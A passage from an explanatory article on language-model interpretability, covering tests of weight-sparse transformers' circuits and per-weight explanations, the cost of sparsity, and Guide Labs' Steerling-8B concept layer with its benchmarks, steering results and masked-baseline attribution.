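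These circuits replaced the missing nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests that the problem may arise because a search over many nodes can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposes removing subsets of the unused nodes, chosen either at random or to disrupt the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on removing one particular combination.

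### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning also requires someone to choose a task. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published a test that needs neither a task nor a circuit. It asks whether a short rule can predict when a single weight matters, across ordinary text. For each weight, the procedure is:

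1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at what the passages have in common.
3. Restore the weight only where a function returns true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs (the recovery). Then restore it only where the function returns false (the inverse).

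A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0004 without it. If restoring the weight only where the function is true brings the loss down to 2.00004, the recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.00038, the inverse is 5%, and the score is 0.90. A weight passes with a score of at least 0.75. The function must also be false in at least half of positions, because otherwise "always true" would get a perfect score. One weight in the Python model passed with the rule that the current token is "import" or "from".

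A rule can fit one sample of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule again on ten fresh samples. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was high and clearly distinguishable from chance.

| Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass | Text used to write the rule | One fresh sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
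| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense model, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture but differ in sparsity. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times the other's. The Python model's lead over Pythia is harder to interpret, because code is full of fixed keywords that are easy to describe with a short rule.

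Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model and 90% of those in the sparse story model have no robust explanation. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which matches none of the columns in its table. Its conclusion that the great majority of parameters have an explanation depends on counting the zero weights as explained. About 99% of the Python model's weights are zero, so about 99% would count as explained even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

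Some of the unexplained weights may have a role that the test can't express, because the Python functions mostly check one token and its neighbours and can't easily represent "this phrase refers to a person" or "we are inside a string". Redundancy could hide the roles of other weights, as it does in any ablation of single parts. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed. Replacing the language model that writes the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

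A pass also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. It can still correct a coarser explanation. One neuron in the Python model seemed simply to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had different rules, some specific to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### The price of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Scattered zeros save little work on chips designed to multiply full matrices. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has matrices with 20 billion entries. During training, many neurons also stop responding to any input, which wastes part of the network.

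At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. However, Gao and colleagues report that models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights are still difficult to keep interpretable. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

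Leo Gao discusses the trade-off in a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Sparse weights are a simple way to ensure that a model has few interactions between its parts and no "interference weights", the connections that superposition creates between unrelated features. Gao says the method comes at "a terrible cost" and regards having to train a special model as a drawback, but tolerates it because the circuits are so clean.

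One way to avoid that drawback is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained simple maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal states at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. Two examples on a four-layer model don't show whether bridges would work for a large model or a complicated behaviour.

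Ordinary language models may also be easier to interpret than proponents of sparse training assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. Small circuits in ordinary models would reduce the advantage of sparse training, though they don't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning.

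### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs avoided most of this overhead by leaving the transformer's weights dense. The concept layer added to its model, Steerling-8B, accounts for only about 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters.

The layer needed a list of concepts before training began. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model to tag each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical ideas, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. A label states that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Training therefore compares the label with the model's estimate that the concept occurs at least once:

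1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₘ)

Here kₜ is the concept's value at token t. Two tokens with values of 0.5 each give 0.75, the same result as one token with a value of 0.75, so the labels don't determine which word should be assigned the concept.

After the last transformer layer, the concept layer rewrites the state h at each position as

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the named concepts, where kᵢ is now the value of concept i and Kᵢ is its direction. The second covers about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training. The residual term ε is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. If w is the column of the output matrix for one token, then

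logit = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·w) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·w) + ε·w

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a position, so a person can read the whole list.

The sum is exact for any set of concepts, because ε is defined as the remainder. A sparse autoencoder attached to a finished model also gives an exact sum of this form. Steerling-8B differs in how it was trained. Labels tie each named concept to a meaning chosen in advance, and dropout on ε discourages the model from relying on the remainder. Further training terms encourage the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss without repeating what those already cover. Early in training, the developers also often replaced the model's concept values with the correct ones to limit concept leakage.

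### How much the concepts carry

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues add up the named and unnamed contributions to a logit, ignoring their signs:

concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The average for the base model is 87.6%. Removing ε would have made it 100% by definition, but in the developers' trials this lowered accuracy too much.

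This percentage includes the unnamed concepts, so it can be higher than the share a person can read. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the concept share is 87.5%, but only an eighth of the logit comes from named concepts. Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also inflate the percentage. If the contributions are +5, −5 and +1, the concept share is 91%, even though the named and unnamed concepts cancel out and the whole logit comes from the residual.

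The concept names scored moderately well, with an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model rated how well the tokens that each named concept promotes fit the concept's description.

### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of compute that spanned a thousandfold range. Some models predicted the next token, and others filled in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best loss fell by about 15% with the concept layer, compared with 13% for ordinary next-token models and 11% for masked-token models without the layer.

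Madsen and colleagues attribute these rates to the list of concepts having the same length at every model size. The concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, so the smallest models start at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. This explanation is better than taking the rates literally, which would mean that the layer eventually improves predictions. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the layer's harm to predictions doesn't grow with scale over this range, but they don't measure that harm at 8 billion parameters. The company's preferred curve, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the actual 2.72.

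The company also compared the base model with six open models of similar size. The table shows each model's average over seven benchmarks and its scores on two of them: MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

| | Average (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
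| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. Each of the six used between 2 and 16 times as much computing as Steerling-8B. But Steerling-8B is almost 16 percentage points behind OLMo 2, and it leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only when GSM8K is included. Without that benchmark, it is slightly behind both. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0% before a later training stage added more mathematics and code.

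None of this isolates the effect of the concept layer, because the seven models also differ in their data and training methods. The gap could come mostly from using less computing power, or the concept layer could account for more of it than Guide Labs believes. A fairer test would be to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the layer. The figures also come from Guide Labs itself, and the scores for the other models come from those models' reports. By contrast, outside researchers (Drori, and separately Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) have scrutinized weight-sparse training.

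### Below the concept layer

The concept sum explains only the last step, from concepts to logits. Suppose the concept "medicine" adds 2 to the logit for "doctor". A small network computes the value of "medicine" from h, which comes from a transformer that has already mixed the prompt's tokens through many layers. The sum doesn't show which words activated the concept. It also doesn't show whether the model detected a medical topic or something that usually accompanies one.

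The guarantee covers only changes made to a concept's value just before the output. With the other terms fixed, such a change shifts each logit by exactly the amount in the sum. Guide Labs instead steers the model by adding the concept's direction to the states in earlier layers, where the sum can't be used to predict the effect. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. A language model rated how clearly the output expressed the chosen concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59.

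Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't respond properly to a kind of change that was absent from its training. They added short training phases with such changes, after which the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Having a direction for each concept was therefore not enough to make the earlier layers respond to it.

### A familiar way to be absent

Guide Labs uses input attribution to find which words mattered, with a mask as the baseline. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masks already marked missing information in its training data. The baseline therefore meets the validity condition for faithfulness.

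Masking too much text harmed the model. Over the main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%, and the MMLU score began to fall about halfway through. The researchers then continued training in two ways on the same new data. The model scored 28.0% on MMLU when masking was centred on 80% and 41.6% when the masked share varied evenly, so they used the varied version.

The attribution scores come from integrated gradients, which moves from the embedding of the mask to the embedding of the actual word. The model was trained on masks and words but never on blends of the two, although the company describes the points in between as states the model was trained on. If only one token moves while the rest of the text stays fixed, the blends don't distort the total, because the slopes add up to the exact effect of masking that token. If all the tokens move together, as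 in the usual form of the method, each token's score depends on how the model responds to blends it wasn't trained on.

A valid baseline also doesn't remove interaction between words. If a prompt mentions twice that a meeting is on Tuesday, masking just one mention may leave the model's answer unchanged, so each gets a score near zero.

Masked training makes it possible to test for this properly. Steerling-8B was trained on text with many different combinations of words missing, so an experimenter can mask both mentions at once and trust the result more than in an ordinary model. Shapley values and interaction searches such as SPEX, which remove large parts of the text in many of their runs, would also be more trustworthy, though they would need as many runs as before.
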